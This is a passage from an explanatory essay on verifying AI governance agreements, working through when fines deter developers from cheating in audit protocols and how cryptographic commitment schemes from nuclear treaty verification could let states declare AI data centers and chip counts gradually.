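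Whether a 50% risk of being caught deters a developer depends on the fine. Suppose a developer that cheats is caught with probability p. It gains G if it succeeds, and if it is caught it gains nothing and pays a fine F. Cheating is profitable on average if (1 − p)G > pF, or equivalently if G > F × p/(1 − p). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

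| Probability of detection | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | €67 million |
| 50% | €600 million |
| 87.5% (three separate 50% checks) | €4.2 billion |
| 99% | €59 billion |

Releasing a frontier model months early could well be worth more than €600 million to such a company, so a single check with a 50% chance of catching cheating would not be enough. Three such checks would be much more convincing. The calculation assumes the regulator always imposes the maximum fine, so a more lenient regulator needs a higher probability of detection. It also covers only cheating in the protocol, not false inputs.

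Fines are much less useful against a state that runs a server, and a security agency has no sales to lose. Covert security is therefore a reasonable choice for keeping developers honest, but protecting developers' secrets from governments calls for protocols that are secure against malicious parties.

The evidence also has to last for years, because the European Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an offense. Interruptions can extend this limit to ten years, and a court case can extend it further. More than one institution should therefore keep dated records of openings and proofs for that long, in case a developer later claims that an opening was forged with a quantum computer.

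### When both sides are states

A state that audits another state can't fine it and usually can't demand its data. States have faced this problem in nuclear arms control for decades. In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but that list could have become a target list if the talks had failed.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to a full list of sites and reveal it gradually. The scheme places a grid of 151,200 points over the country, about a mile apart, and makes each point a leaf in a Merkle tree. An estimated 100 to 200 leaves would hold commitments to details of a site, and the rest would hold commitments to nothing. North Korea would first hand over only the root of the tree, which could be as short as 256 bits. As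 talks progressed, it would open the leaves one by one, and inspectors would visit the sites to compare them with the declaration.

The grid also helps inspectors find sites that are missing from the declaration. If the United States suspected activity at some location, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the leaf for that location listed a site. If it did, the two sides could plan a later inspection, and if not, a special inspection would follow immediately. North Korea would therefore have good reason to make the original list complete.

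Philippe and colleagues let each state propose a hash function and combine the two so that the result is secure if either one is. Neither state therefore has to trust the other's choice of cryptography. Each commitment also contains a random number from the inspecting side, which proves that the commitment was not prepared before that number existed. An AI agreement could include both features, which would avoid the problem of a single state generating the parameters.

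A later proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), translates treaty limits into a cryptographic framework. It lets each side challenge the other's earlier commitments and verify selected parts of an inventory without seeing the rest.

States could commit to a map of their AI data centers in the same way, with the number of chips at each site. The United Nations brief warns that even locations and computing capacity can reveal strategic information, so gradual disclosure may be easier to accept than a full list. But chips are much easier to move than missile facilities, and satellites are less likely to detect a truck full of servers. A single declaration could soon be out of date. For such cases, Philippe and colleagues suggest regular declarations that the state would sign and link in a hash chain. For AI chips, these might have to be monthly, since a frontier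 model can be trained in a few months.
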